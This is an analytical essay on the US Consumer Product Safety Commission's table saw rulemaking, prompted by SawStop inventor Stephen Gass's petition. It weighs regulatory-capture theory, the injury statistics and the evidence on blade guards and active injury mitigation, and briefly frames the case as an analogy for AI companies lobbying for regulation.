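# When makers of safety technology lobby for mandates: the table saw rulemaking and AI companies' policy positions

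## The table saw, the inventor and the safety agency

A safety mandate requires every maker of a product to build in some protection against harm. Sometimes the company that lobbies for the mandate also sells the protection or owns the patents on it. In 2003, for example, Stephen Gass, who had invented a device that stops a table saw's blade when it touches skin, asked the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) to require such protection on every new table saw. The established manufacturers fought the idea. The Commission proposed a rule in 2017, revised the proposal in 2023 and gave up the effort in 2025. AI companies now ask governments for rules on AI, and they face the same objection Gass did, that the company asking for the rule stands to profit from it.

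### The saw

A table saw has a motor-driven circular blade that rises through a flat table. The operator lays a board on the table and pushes it into the blade, using a guide to keep the cut straight. Most work is ripping, which means cutting along the length of the board. The operator has to remove the traditional blade guard for cuts that stop partway through the wood, such as grooves.

CPSC's *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2023) sorts the saws into three types, without exact boundaries between them. Bench saws are light enough to carry to a building site. Contractor saws are quieter and more accurate, and mostly stay in home workshops. Cabinet saws have a strong motor inside a solid base, and their weight damps vibration. The lifetimes in the table are estimates that the Power Tool Institute, the manufacturers' trade association, supplied for the Commission's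 notice in the Federal Register (2011).

| Type | Weight | Price | Share of units sold | Expected life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bench saw | 34–133 lb | $129–$1,499 | 79% | 6 years (inexpensive models) |
| Contractor saw | 200–400 lb | $599–$2,000 | 15% | 17 years |
| Cabinet saw | 300–1,000 lb | $1,399–$5,000 | 6% | 24 years (expensive models) |

A mandate that added a few hundred dollars to the price of every saw would matter little to someone buying a $5,000 cabinet saw, but it could triple the price of the cheapest bench saw, and about four in five buyers choose a bench saw. When the Commission made its first proposal, SawStop's own bench model sold for $1,300 to $1,400, according to CPSC's *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2017).

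A saw type's share of sales is not a good measure of its share of injuries. Chowdhury and Paul (2011), in *Survey of Injuries Involving Stationary Saws*, interviewed people whom hospitals had treated in 2007 and 2008. Of the injured operators, 68.7 percent described their saw as a fixed cabinet saw and 10.5 percent as a bench saw. Cabinet saws last longer and do heavier work, which could account for some of the gap. But public comments on the survey later led Commission staff to doubt its data on saw types, so the breakdown is not reliable evidence.

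The CPSC estimated that Americans had about 10 million table saws in use in 2021. In 2011 the CPSC counted at least 15 manufacturers and importers, and the Institute put its members' share of sales at about 85 percent. Most manufacturers were large international corporations that earned only a small part of their revenue from table saws.

### How a hand meets the blade

The Commission calls the harm a blade-contact injury, and it happens in two main ways. One is kickback. If the two halves of a board close up behind the cut and pinch the spinning blade, the blade throws the wood back towards the operator. The operator may lose control of the board, or the board may drag a hand along with it. Chowdhury and Paul found that the operator's hand went into the saw in 65.2 percent of injuries caused by kickback.

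The other way is a lapse of attention, such as reaching over the blade to pick up a piece already cut. Emergency departments treated an estimated 66,900 blade-contact injuries to operators over 2007 and 2008, according to the 2011 notice in the Federal Register. About 23,800 followed kickback and 39,600 did not, and it was unclear whether the remaining 3,500 or so did. The kickback injuries were more severe, with amputations making up 15.6 percent of them and 9.5 percent of the rest.

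Two accidents show the difference. *Statement Of Commissioner Robert S. Adler on the CPSC Proposed Mandatory Standard* (Adler, 2017) describes Josh Ward, a high school student who lost two fingers while helping his woodshop teacher, when a board caught in the saw and pulled his hand into the blade. Adler sat on the Commission and voted for the 2017 proposal, so he chose the story to persuade. Salon's *Power tool industry too powerful to regulate?* describes Adam Thull, who lunged to catch a panel falling off the table and ran his forearm into the blade.

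Manufacturers use conventional devices against both dangers. A guard covers the blade. A riving knife, a curved metal plate just behind the blade, prevents much kickback by keeping the halves of the board apart, but it doesn't protect someone who reaches across a running saw. Since January 2010 the industry's voluntary standard has required both devices, in the form of a modular blade guard that the user can take off and put back. Underwriters Laboratories (UL), a private standards body, publishes the standard, and industry members vote on its contents.

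### The invention and the petition

Gass was a patent attorney in Portland, Oregon, with a doctorate in physics and a workshop behind his house. In 1999 he wondered whether a machine could stop a saw blade fast enough to save a finger. He built a prototype and tested it with hot dogs. Adler recounts that he then tested it with his own finger and got a small nick. The system puts a weak electrical signal on the blade, senses the change when skin touches it, and jams an aluminium block into the teeth within about five milliseconds. Commission staff use the term active injury mitigation (AIM) for any system that detects a person's contact or near-contact with the blade and then stops or retracts it.

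Gass at first planned to license the device and let others manufacture it. He and his partners showed it at a woodworking fair in Atlanta in August 2000, won a top prize, and briefed the Power Tool Institute that November. Several manufacturers negotiated, but none of the talks produced a working licence.

The petition to the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) was partly the agency's own idea. According to Salon, Gass's partner David Fanning recalled people at two manufacturers asking whether SawStop had been to the CPSC, and the partners had to ask what the CPSC was. Commission engineers evaluated the prototype in 2001 and judged the concept valid, and the agency's head gave SawStop a safety award. Gass said that one of those engineers, Caroleene Paul, then suggested a petition, because an agency with few resources was more likely to look into the matter if someone petitioned it.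 A Commission spokesman confirmed the account. Paul went on to co-write the 2011 injury survey, and the Commission's notices of 2011, 2017 and 2023 all list Paul as the contact. This history weakens the picture of a company pressing its business plan on a regulator, and it also means that some staff favoured looking into the device before any petition had arrived.

More than 300 woodworkers, shop teachers and others signed the petition, dated 15 April 2003. It cited 30,000 table saw injuries a year, about a tenth of them amputations, and requested a performance standard, which sets the result a product must achieve and lets the manufacturer choose how to achieve it. The petition did not ask the Commission to prescribe SawStop's brake, but Salon judged that the standard would most likely have required SawStop "or something like it". In 2003 nobody sold anything like it, and SawStop did not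 yet sell a saw. The partners raised $3 million from about 30 investors to make their own, and the first went on sale in November 2004.

### How the Commission makes a rule

Congress created the Commission in 1972 to protect the public against unreasonable risks from consumer products. OpenJurist's *15 USC 2056* limits safety standards to performance requirements, or warnings and instructions, so the Commission could not have ordered manufacturers to fit a particular brake. It eventually proposed a test in which a probe that stands in for a finger approaches the spinning blade at one metre per second, and the saw must limit the cut to 3.5 millimetres.

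A rule that begins with a petition passes through four stages. In the first, staff study the petition, the public comments on it, and the commissioners vote on whether to take it up. Gass's petition drew 69 comments. In July 2006 the CPSC staff's *Petition CP 03-2, Performance Standards for Table Saws* (2006) recommended granting it, and on 11 July the commissioners voted two to one to do so. Four days later the Commission lost its quorum, the minimum number of members it needs to act, and the matter stalled.

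The second stage is an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, in which the Commission describes the product and the risk, lays out the alternatives (including reliance on a voluntary standard) and asks for evidence, but does not propose the text of a rule. The table saw notice appeared in October 2011 and drew about 1,600 comments. The third stage is the proposal, which contains the text of the rule and a preliminary analysis of its costs and benefits, and opens another round of written comments and oral presentations. To issue a final rule, the Commission must publish a final analysis, explain why it rejected the alternatives, answer the significant objections and make the findings the statute requires. The table saw rule never reached that last stage, although CPSC's *Record of Commission Action* (2019) shows that the commissioners voted four to one to have staff prepare a final rule.

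### What the statute demands

The Commission must first find that the rule is reasonably necessary to reduce an "unreasonable risk" of injury, and that it serves the public interest. The statute does not define that term, and the commissioners disagreed about its meaning in 2017. Joseph Mohorovic, who voted against the proposal, relied on *Aqua Slide*, a 1978 court decision about swimming pool slides. Under that decision, people's choice to accept a danger may be reasonable if they know how severe and how frequent it is and how to avoid it. Adler replied by citing *Southland Mower*, in which the same court later held that injuries from foreseeable misuse count, including those that follow when users defeat a safety shield. He added that knowing a blade can cut is different from knowing how likely an injury is, or how kickback causes one.

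*Southland Mower* looks like the closer precedent because it also concerned a spinning blade and a guard that people remove. But the court saw no evidence that consumers accurately understood the risk, and table saw owners may be more practised. In Chowdhury and Paul's survey, 76.7 percent of injured operators had used the saw more than ten times in the previous year. This is some evidence that they were familiar with the machine, but weaker evidence that they knew how likely an injury was.

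Where industry has adopted and implemented a voluntary standard, the Commission must also find, before issuing its own rule, that the standard is unlikely to reduce the risk adequately or that manufacturers are unlikely to comply with it substantially. The Congressional Research Service's *The Consumer Product Safety Act* describes a duty to defer to such standards in most instances. This gave table saw manufacturers an advantage, because the companies that opposed the mandate also voted on the voluntary standard that could make a mandate unnecessary.

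The rule's benefits must "bear a reasonable relationship" to its costs. Adler read this as requiring benefits to come reasonably close to costs, but not strictly to exceed them. He acknowledged that, to the best of his knowledge, the agency had always required benefits to exceed costs, and he saw no reason to depart from that here. The rule must also impose the least burdensome requirement that would prevent or adequately reduce the injuries.

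None of these findings depends on who asked for the rule or why. The petitioner's gain is indirectly relevant, because the Commission must consider a rule's probable effect on the product's cost and availability, and how to meet the rule's aim "while minimizing adverse effects on competition". If every manufacturer had to buy a licence from one patent holder, that would matter to both considerations.

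### From petition to withdrawal

In 2017, while the Commission was still deliberating, TTS Tooltechnic Systems, the German parent of the toolmaker Festool, bought SawStop and all of its patents, according to JLC's *TTS Tooltechnic Systems Acquires SawStop*. By then SawStop was about to ship its 100,000th saw, according to Woodworker's Journal's *TTS Tooltechnic Systems Acquires SawStop*. Gass has since retired from the company. Woodworking Network's *CPSC drops plan to require table saw safety devices* reports a late concession on patents in February 2024 and the Commission's announcement on 20 August 2025 that it would drop the rule. The Commission then published a formal notice in the Federal Register (2025), under which any new attempt must begin with a new proposal.

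| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| April 2003 | Gass and others petition the Commission | Federal Register |
| October 2011 | Advance notice; commissioners vote 5–0 | Federal Register |
| May 2017 | First proposal appears, after a 3–2 vote | CPSC |
| July 2017 (expected completion) | TTS, the parent of Festool, buys SawStop | JLC |
| November 2023 | Revised proposal appears, after a 3–1 vote | CPSC |
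| February 2024 | SawStop agrees to share one key patent if the Commission adopts the rule | Woodworking Network |
| September 2025 | Commission formally withdraws the proposal | Federal Register |

People who followed the campaign disagreed about the motives behind it. The Power Tool Institute told the Commission that Gass and SawStop "primarily are motivated by their own monetary gain". Woodworking Network, whose writer owns a SawStop, reports that many saw the campaign as a safety crusade. Feldman (2023), a commissioner who later became acting chairman, wrote to Gass and TTS to ask which patents the proposed standard would make essential and whether the owners would license them on fair terms.

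Both descriptions of Gass could be accurate. A rule can prevent thousands of amputations and also enrich the man who asked for it, and a sincere inventor can ask for a rule whose costs exceed its benefits. A commissioner cannot decide on such a petition by judging the petitioner's character, but cannot ignore his financial interest either. How should anyone judge a mandate whose advocate would profit from it?

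## What has to be shown before lobbying counts as capture

When the advocate of a mandate would profit from it, people tend to confuse three questions: whether the advocate is self-interested, whether the rule is good, and whether the advocate turned the regulator away from the public interest. The Power Tool Institute's complaint that Gass and SawStop mainly wanted money was a claim about motive, and did not show that a blade brake costs more than it is worth or that Commission staff had done SawStop an improper favour.

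Still, the suspicion behind the complaint has a long history in economics. Economists' theories explain well how a company can gain from a rule, but they are less helpful for telling a good rule from a bad one.

### Why an industry would want regulation

Stigler (1971), in *The Theory of Economic Regulation*, argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation and benefits from it more than anyone else does. He rejected the view that governments regulate mainly to protect the public. Governments can compel people, which companies can't, and Stigler listed four things an industry might want from that power: a cash subsidy, barriers against new competitors, action against substitute products (butter producers would like margarine suppressed) and fixed prices. Cash is less attractive than barriers to entry because it draws in new firms that claim a share, while barriers keep the gain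 with the firms already there.

The losers put up with this because each loses so little. Stigler put the cost of American oil import quotas at $5 billion or more a year, but no single driver lost enough to make it worth studying the quotas, let alone campaigning against them. The refiners had enough at stake to justify the effort. By this reasoning, the saw manufacturers should have had an advantage over Gass, since they were few, large and already organised, while the people a brake would save from injury did not know they would need it.

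Stigler tested the theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Railways competed with trucks mainly over short distances, so he expected stricter limits where the average rail haul was short, and looser ones where farmers owned many trucks or the roads were good. For four-wheel trucks, these three factors accounted for about half of the variation in limits among 48 states. Texas and Louisiana allowed a payload of 14,000 pounds on a truck that served one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the railway. Concern for the roads does not easily explain that difference. A second test, on the dates when states began licensing various occupations, gave the theory weaker support. Stigler conceded that the results were "not robust", and more than half of the estimated effects were statistically insignificant.

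George Stigler wrote that economists should deduce a policy's intended effects from its actual effects. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object that this makes capture theory too easy to confirm. They cite the economist Roger Noll, who pointed out that any regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners will almost certainly find some.

Sam Peltzman, who extended Stigler's theory, takes a less absolute view. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), he says a rule can improve health or safety on balance and still hurt competition. For example, large drug companies can afford to prove that a medicine is safe and effective far more easily than small innovators can.

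### Bootleggers and Baptists

In 1976 the economist Bruce Yandle took a government job reviewing proposed regulations, expecting to teach regulators how to avoid needless costs. He found that many of them already knew some economics, and that people from the affected industries sometimes feared he would get a costly rule removed. *Bootleggers and Baptists* (Yandle, 1983) explains this with the example of laws that close bars and liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists support such laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because their legal competitors have to close.

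Yandle (1999), in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, added that social regulation lasts when both groups demand it, and that the bootlegger's influence usually shows in a rule's details. His best example is the US Clean Air Act of 1977, which required expensive scrubbers on every new coal-fired power plant, even one that burned low-sulphur coal. Environmental groups mostly approved, and so did interests tied to high-sulphur coal in the eastern states, because a power company that had to buy a scrubber anyway had less reason to pay for low-sulphur coal from the west.

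Yandle also thought that a company with a patented technology was unlikely to support a performance standard, since competitors might find a cheaper way to meet it. Gass asked for a performance standard, but this counts only slightly in his favour, because the Commission could not have prescribed his brake anyway. And if only one known device can pass the test, a performance standard works much like an order to buy that device.

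The theory explains how a coalition forms, and it fits many rules. Yandle remarked that once people know the theory, they see bootleggers and Baptists everywhere. If nearly every rule has a bootlegger behind it, finding one behind the table saw rule does little to distinguish it from rules worth having.

### How a rule that costs everyone money can profit one company

A company can profit from a rule that raises its own costs. According to *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983), it gains if the rule lets it raise its price, at its current output, by more than the rule adds to its average cost. It doesn't have to drive anyone out of business. One of the paper's examples is a mandatory product standard, which may exclude rivals while costing the company that wants it almost nothing.

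In a hypothetical market, Company A can make a saw for $350. Its rivals need $400 per saw, including a normal return on their investment, and competition among them brings the price to $400. A new rule then adds $100 to the cost of each rival saw but only $40 to each of A's, because A has already designed the safety device.

| | Before the rule | After the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals' cost per saw | $400 | $500 |
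| Market price | $400 | $500 |
| Company A's cost per saw | $350 | $390 |
| Company A's profit per saw | $50 | $110 |
| Company A's profit on 10,000 saws | $500,000 | $1,100,000 |

Every manufacturer now pays more to make a saw, and A's profit has more than doubled. The rivals still break even on each saw, though they sell fewer. In a real market the price might not rise by the full $100, because some rivals could absorb part of the cost and some buyers would decide against buying a saw. A gains as long as the price rises by more than $40. It would gain more if it also collected a licence fee on each rival saw.

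In *A Bidding Analysis of Special Interest Regulation*, Salop, Scheffman and Schwartz (1984) applied the idea to lobbying and asked how much a company must spend to get such a rule when its rivals will spend to stop it. The company can spend least when the rule burdens companies that have not yet entered the market, because they have sunk nothing into the business and have less to lose. Established companies have profits to defend and will fight harder. Economists call this spending rent-seeking, which means using up resources to secure profits that regulation creates. As *Rent Dissipation and the Social Cost of Price Policy* explains, those resources could have gone into productive work, so rent-seeking is a cost to society on top of the cost of the rule.

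Salop and his co-authors also proposed a test. If a rule could not plausibly raise rivals' costs and bring its advocate a profit, an observer can rule out rent-seeking. If it could, rent-seeking remains a possible explanation, but the rule may still be a good one. In the saw example, buyers pay $100 more and get nothing for it. If the device instead spared them injuries worth $150 per saw, they would be $50 better off on each saw, and A's profit would be at least as large as before. Salop and Scheffman acknowledged that consumers can gain at a higher price if the change makes the product more valuable to them.

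Whether a company did gain is a question of fact, and reading only the company's documents can lead to the wrong answer. In *20 Years of Raising Rivals' Costs*, Scheffman and Higgins recall a Federal Trade Commission investigation of the large American oil companies, which the agency suspected of squeezing independent petrol sellers. The companies' documents repeatedly expressed worry about the independents and hinted at shutting them out. But the data showed that the independents were growing, partly because the oil companies were selling them more fuel.

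Economists had argued that the federal limits on cotton dust in textile mills gave large mills an advantage over small ones. Hughes, Magat and Ricks (1986) tested this in *The Economic Consequences of the OSHA Cotton Dust Standards*, using share prices around the main events in the rule's history. They found no advantage for larger firms, and their best estimate was that cotton firms lost about 23 percent of their market value. The price changes around individual events were not statistically significant, so the size of the loss is uncertain. Even so, the study is evidence against the claim that investors expected the big firms to profit.

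### What a claim of capture has to prove

Stigler's article is the usual reference for regulatory capture, although Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, note that he never used the phrase in it. Carpenter and Moss offer a definition that is much harder to satisfy than the everyday one. Capture occurs when an industry, by its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly directs regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Anyone who alleges it should be able to do three things:

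- give an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could prove wrong
- show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's
- show that the industry meant this to happen, and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of the shift.

Showing capture takes more than showing that a rule benefits industry, because the benefit could be a mistake or a by-product of a rule that serves the public. Evidence of a motive is also insufficient, and even written evidence of a plan can fall short. In 1892 Richard Olney, a lawyer for corporations, advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission, because it would come to share the railways' outlook and could be useful to them. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof that the railways captured the commission. Carpenter and Moss point out that it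 proves only that one man with a stake in the outcome expected the railways to do so.

In *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, Moss and Carpenter describe another supposedly classic case of capture. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to open more of the spectrum to broadcasting, which protected existing stations from competition. A study of the record found essentially no evidence that the stations had captured the commission. All the major interest groups, including listeners and the makers of radios, had supported the decision.

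Capture also comes in degrees. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a rule free of undue influence would bring $100 million in benefits and cost $60 million, for a net benefit of $40 million. If an industry's influence reduces the net benefit by $15 million, the public is still $25 million better off than with no rule. Moss and Carpenter call this weak capture, and the sensible response is to repair the rule. If the influence reduces the net benefit by $50 million, the public is $10 million worse off than with no rule. This is strong capture, and it can justify scrapping or replacing the rule.

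An industry can also capture a regulator to get less regulation. Carpenter and Moss call this corrosive capture, and they suspect it is now more common than the kind Stigler described. So a critic could use the table saw record to accuse SawStop of capturing the Commission to get a rule proposed, or the manufacturers of capturing it to get the rule dropped. Both accusations need the same proof. Gass was still outside the regulated industry when he petitioned, but the definition can cover any special interest. His early contact with Commission engineers is not enough to show capture. A critic would have to show that the staff's conclusions departed from what the evidence supported, and that SawStop's efforts caused the departure.

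Carpenter and Moss accept that this high bar may lead scholars to miss some real capture, but they think false alarms are far more common at present. The bar is less of a problem for a commissioner deciding on a proposed rule, who can reject a bad rule without proving capture.

### How much a request reveals

A company's request for a rule is some evidence that the rule is good, but the evidence is weaker if the company would probably have asked for a bad rule too. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

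In a hypothetical set of 100 good rules and 100 bad ones, a company that would profit from all of them asks for 90 of the good rules and 70 of the bad ones, leaving out those too weak to argue for in public. Of the 160 rules it asks for, 90 are good, so its support for a rule should raise an observer's estimate that the rule is good only from 50 percent to about 56 percent. A second company would lose money under every rule. It asks for 30 of the good ones, perhaps because its managers care about the harm, and only 5 of the bad ones. Since 30 of those 35 rules are good, its support should raise the estimate from 50 percent to about 86 percent.

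| What the observer sees | Good rules, of 100 | Bad rules, of 100 | Chance the rule is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company that would profit asks | 90 | 70 | 56% |
| The company that would profit does not ask | 10 | 30 | 25% |
| The company that would lose asks | 30 | 5 | 86% |
| The company that would lose does not ask | 70 | 95 | 42% |
| The one that would profit asks, the one that would lose does not | 63 | 66.5 | 49% |

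By Bayes' rule, starting from even odds, the chance that a requested rule is good is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.7), or about 56%, if the company requesting it would profit, and 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.05), or about 86%, if the company would lose. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, draws the same lesson from an earlier model of political advice, in which an adviser with a known bias is most informative when the advice goes against that bias.

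The last row of the table is the closest to the table saw dispute. It assumes that, for a rule of given quality, each company decides without regard to the other. When the inventor asks for the rule and the manufacturers refuse to support it, both sides have acted as their interests would predict, and the observer is back at roughly even odds. A request for the mandate from a manufacturer with no device of its own would have been much stronger evidence for the rule than Gass's request was.

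The result depends heavily on the figure of 70. If the company that would profit asked for only 30 of the bad rules, its request would raise the chance to 75 percent, so a company with a record of asking only for rules that turned out well deserves more trust. Whatever the numbers, an advocate's profit can't by itself make a rule bad. It only weakens the advocate's word as evidence, so the observer has to examine the rule itself.

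Motive matters more when the advocate also supplies the data. Anyone can check a count of injuries against hospital records, but outsiders will find it much harder to check a company's forecast of what its device will cost other manufacturers, or to know which tests the company left out. Moss and Carpenter report Nolan McCarty's argument that regulators of complicated industries depend on companies for specialised information, so their decisions can seem to favour industry even when they are honestly pursuing the public interest. Moss and Carpenter discuss safeguards that include independent experts and an outside review of costs and benefits. Opponents supply data too, as the Power Tool Institute did on the lifetimes of saws.

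### Six checks

Since nobody can show that a regulator strayed from the public interest without first working out where that interest lay, the merits of the rule come before the conduct of the people involved. For a mandate with an interested advocate, six things need checking:

1. The hazard: how much harm occurs, how good the data are, and how much harm would remain without a new rule.
2. The remedy: whether the proposed protection prevents that harm in ordinary use, and what new problems it brings.
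3. The costs and benefits, recalculated on assumptions that the advocate did not supply.
4. The advocate's gain, and what the advocate has bound itself to give up. A promise to license a patent on fair terms is worth more if other companies can enforce it.
5. The opponents' interests: what they would lose under the rule, and which of the figures in the record came from them.
6. The decision-maker's conduct: whether the agency tested what each side told it, answered the serious objections, and gave reasons that its own evidence supports.

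## Whether the hazard is real and the device removes it

Both sides in the table saw dispute accepted that the blades cut off fingers. They disagreed about how many of these injuries would continue without a new rule, because manufacturers had been selling saws with a better guard since 2010. They also disagreed about how reliably AIM would prevent the remaining injuries. The evidence on the guard is conflicting, and part of the evidence on AIM came from SawStop.

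### How many people table saws injure

The Commission estimates injuries from the National Electronic Injury Surveillance System, a nationally representative sample of hospital emergency departments. Staff read the records, pick out the table saw cases that appear to involve blade contact (about 650 in most years) and scale the count up to the whole country. CPSC estimates that blade contact caused 92 percent of the table saw injuries treated in emergency departments in 2015. The national figures below come from CPSC's 2023 notice.

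| Year | Estimated blade-contact injuries | 95% confidence interval | Saws in use (millions) | Injuries per 10,000 saws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 30,100 | 24,000–36,200 | 8.67 | 34.7 |
| 2011 | 29,600 | 24,300–35,000 | 8.56 | 34.7 |
| 2012 | 29,500 | 24,100–34,900 | 8.47 | 34.8 |
| 2013 | 29,500 | 24,500–34,500 | 8.38 | 35.2 |
| 2014 | 30,300 | 25,300–35,300 | 8.31 | 36.4 |
| 2015 | 30,800 | 25,100–36,500 | 8.27 | 37.2 |
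| 2016 | 30,000 | 25,000–35,000 | 8.22 | 36.5 |
| 2017 | 31,300 | 25,800–36,700 | 8.20 | 38.1 |
| 2018 | 31,300 | 25,500–37,100 | 8.29 | 37.8 |
| 2019 | 30,300 | 24,900–35,700 | 8.50 | 35.6 |
| 2020 | 34,600 | 27,800–41,300 | 8.84 | 39.1 |
| 2021 | 30,000 | 24,100–35,900 | 10.04 | 29.9 |

Staff fitted a straight line through the yearly counts and calculated the p-value, which is the probability of getting a slope at least that steep if there were no real trend. It was 0.44 for the number of injuries and 0.86 for the rate per saw. Statisticians usually require a value below 0.05 before they call a trend significant. Staff found no significant trend in amputations or hospital admissions either.

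This does not prove that injuries held steady. The interval for a single year extends almost a fifth above and below the estimate, so a modest fall could easily go undetected. A fall by half could hardly go undetected, which matters for the argument about guards.

Hospital records contain little about the saw or the accident, so after the 2007–2008 survey the Commission tried three more times to collect those details. In a study of injuries from 2014 and 2015, staff found that people's answers depended on which interviewer had telephoned them, and statisticians advised against using the interviews. In a 2016 study, the type of saw remained unknown in 62 percent of completed investigations. In 2017 the Commission ran a special study in which its own field investigators followed up the cases, and the results were usable.

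The special study estimated that emergency departments treated 26,501 blade-contact injuries in 2017, which is lower than the table's estimate of 31,300 but within that estimate's interval. The routine count probably includes some injuries that the blade did not cause and misses blade injuries that hospitals filed under an unspecified type of saw. CPSC's *Table Saw Update* (2019) acknowledges both errors and says that staff did not know how large either was.

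Fingers accounted for 96.4 percent of the injuries in the special study. Hospitals diagnosed 60.9 percent of the injuries as lacerations, 20.6 percent as fractures and 10.7 percent as amputations. Reviewers compared these diagnoses with the investigators' reports and found that some of the lacerations were much worse than the diagnosis suggested. Their revised breakdown was 14,100 ordinary lacerations, 4,000 severe ones, 3,500 amputations, and 4,900 fractures or avulsions (wounds in which tissue tears away). By that count, nearly half the injuries were worse than an ordinary laceration.

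Many injured people go to a doctor's office instead of a hospital. The Commission has no count of them, so it uses a statistical model to project their number from the emergency cases. For 2017 the model added 22,675 injuries, almost half of the Commission's headline total of 49,176.

The special study also found that bench saws accounted for 60.7 percent of the injuries and cabinet saws for 9.2 percent, whereas most of the injured operators in Chowdhury and Paul's earlier survey had said they were using a cabinet saw. The new figures are more credible because reviewers classified each saw from its model, weight and photographs. They imply about 40 emergency visits a year for every 10,000 bench saws in use, or about four visits for every 100 saws over the ten-year life that staff assume for a bench saw.

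Whether four in 100 is a lot depends partly on how much people use the saws. Gass and the Power Tool Institute, who disagreed on most other points, both told the Commission to measure risk by hours of use. Staff accepted the point but had no data on hours of use.

### Whether the new guard had already solved the problem

The traditional guard combined a hood, a plate behind the blade and a set of anti-kickback teeth in a single unit. An operator who removed it to cut a groove lost all that protection. With the modular guard, the hood comes off separately and the riving knife stays in place. If the modular guard worked, injuries should have fallen as new saws replaced old ones.

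The special study suggested that it worked very well. Staff grouped the injuries by the type of guard the manufacturer had supplied, whether or not the operator was using it when injured.

| | Saws sold with a traditional guard | Saws sold with a modular guard | Guard type unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated injuries, 2017 | 17,800 | 3,200 | 5,200 |
| Estimated saws in use | 2.9 million | 3.9 million | – |
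| Injuries per 10,000 saws | 60.76 | 8.19 | – |

The study reported that the risk was 7.19 times as high on saws with the traditional guard. Commission economists used 7.4 in 2019, which is the ratio of the two published rates. Either figure implies a risk reduction of about 85 percent, roughly what staff expected from AIM, and buyers were already getting it without a new rule. If the finding was right, the mandate would lose most of its projected benefit.

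The manufacturers' Power Tool Institute welcomed the study, telling the Commission that it confirmed the voluntary standard was working and even understated the guard's benefits, because staff had misjudged saw sales and lifespans. The institute's *Facts About CPSC's Proposed Table Saw Rule* still argues that voluntary standards are improving safety.

Gass objected that the finding didn't fit the national injury count, and so did David Pittle, a former commissioner writing with five consumer groups that had long campaigned for the rule. In *Consumer Comments on CPSC Table Saw Special Study*, Pittle (2019) started from two figures for 2017: hospitals treated an estimated 32,804 table saw injuries of all kinds, and 57 percent of the saws in use had come with a modular guard. At the old level of risk, those saws would have caused 0.57 × 32,804, or about 18,700 injuries. At one-seventh of the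 risk, they would have caused about 2,700. The annual total should therefore have fallen by about 16,000 as the new saws spread, but it had been 32,669 in 2010, almost the same as in 2017.

This objection is hard to answer. It implies that injuries should have fallen by about half, a drop far too large for sampling error to conceal. Growth in the number of saws could not have hidden it either, because the number in use declined slightly over those years. Blade-contact injuries did fall, from an average of about 34,000 a year from 2004 to 2009 to about 30,300 from 2010 to 2018. But this decline had already happened by 2010, when few saws in use had the new guard, and the count did not fall further as the guard spread.

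Still, unknown guard types alone can't explain the gap in the special study. Even if every injury with an unknown guard type had happened on a saw with a modular guard, the risk on the older saws would be nearly three times as high. The estimate of saws in use is less certain, because staff built it from sales figures and product lifetimes, partly supplied by the Power Tool Institute. In 2019 they estimated that Americans had 6.9 million table saws in 2017, and by 2023 they had raised their 2017 figure to 8.2 million. If many more old saws were still in use than staff had assumed, the risk on each of them would be lower. The sample was also small, with only 25 investigated cases on saws sold with the modular guard.

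A difference between the owners could reconcile the two findings. If cautious or occasional woodworkers bought most of the new saws while people who cut wood every day kept their old ones, new saws would have a lower injury rate than old ones even if the guard made no difference, and the national total would not change. The Commission raised a version of this explanation in 2023. Its reservations about the special study were that it covered a single year, that the guard was unknown in many cases, and that it did not show whether people who bought the newer saws were more safety-conscious.

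In 2019 staff had written more frankly that they were "unable to explain" the conflict. They recommended a new injury study and a survey of uninjured saw owners, to compare the two groups' habits. The survey would have cost at least $1 million. In 2023 the Commission still relied on the 2017 study and a longer run of hospital estimates. It concluded from the flat trend that the voluntary standard had not worked.

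That conclusion is somewhat stronger than the data support. The trend is good evidence against a sevenfold effect. But if the modular guard had reduced the risk on each new saw by a fifth, national injuries would have been only about a tenth lower by 2017, and a change of that size might not be detectable in the hospital data.

CPSC also argued that even if the sevenfold figure were right, tens of thousands of people were still getting hurt each year. This is a weak argument for a rule that covers only new saws, because most of those injuries happened on old saws, according to the special study's figures. If all 6.9 million saws had the modular guard and its rate of 8.19 injuries per 10,000, about 5,600 people a year would need emergency treatment, compared with 26,500 in 2017.

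### Whether people leave the guard on

The guard was not in use in an estimated 88.9 percent of the 2017 injuries. Among the investigated cases, it was off in 91 of 102 on saws with a traditional guard and 22 of 25 on saws with a modular one. The Power Tool Institute's own analysis of 299 accidents from 2007 to 2015 found that guards were removed less often, but more than half of the people injured on saws with a modular guard had still taken it off.

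In a 2015 survey, 80 percent of respondents said that some circumstances require removing the modular guard. They reported leaving it off sometimes (28 percent), often (17 percent) or always (14 percent). CPSC (2016), in a statement on the survey, called the modular guard a significant improvement but said that any guard's effectiveness depends on the operator's willingness to use it.

These numbers may be evidence that guards work. If a mounted guard gave no protection, the share of injuries with the guard off should match the share of cutting that people do with it off. Fewer than a third of respondents said they left it off often or always, yet it was off in almost nine injuries out of ten. Some of the difference could arise because careless people remove guards, or because the cuts that require removal are more dangerous. Even so, the pattern is consistent with guards protecting people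 while they are on the saw. AIM would be most useful when the guard is off, because it still works then.

### How a saw reacts to a finger

SawStop's system puts an electrical signal on the blade. Dry wood hardly affects the signal, but a finger draws some of it away because the human body holds electric charge, a property called capacitance. That change releases an aluminium brake. As the blade stops, its momentum carries it below the table. The user then has to replace the brake cartridge and the blade.

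The Bosch REAXX, a portable saw that went on sale in 2016, also detected the body electrically. It used a small explosive charge to force the whole blade assembly below the table, and had no brake to stop the blade. By 2023, Bosch no longer sold the saw in the United States, after losing a patent case to SawStop.

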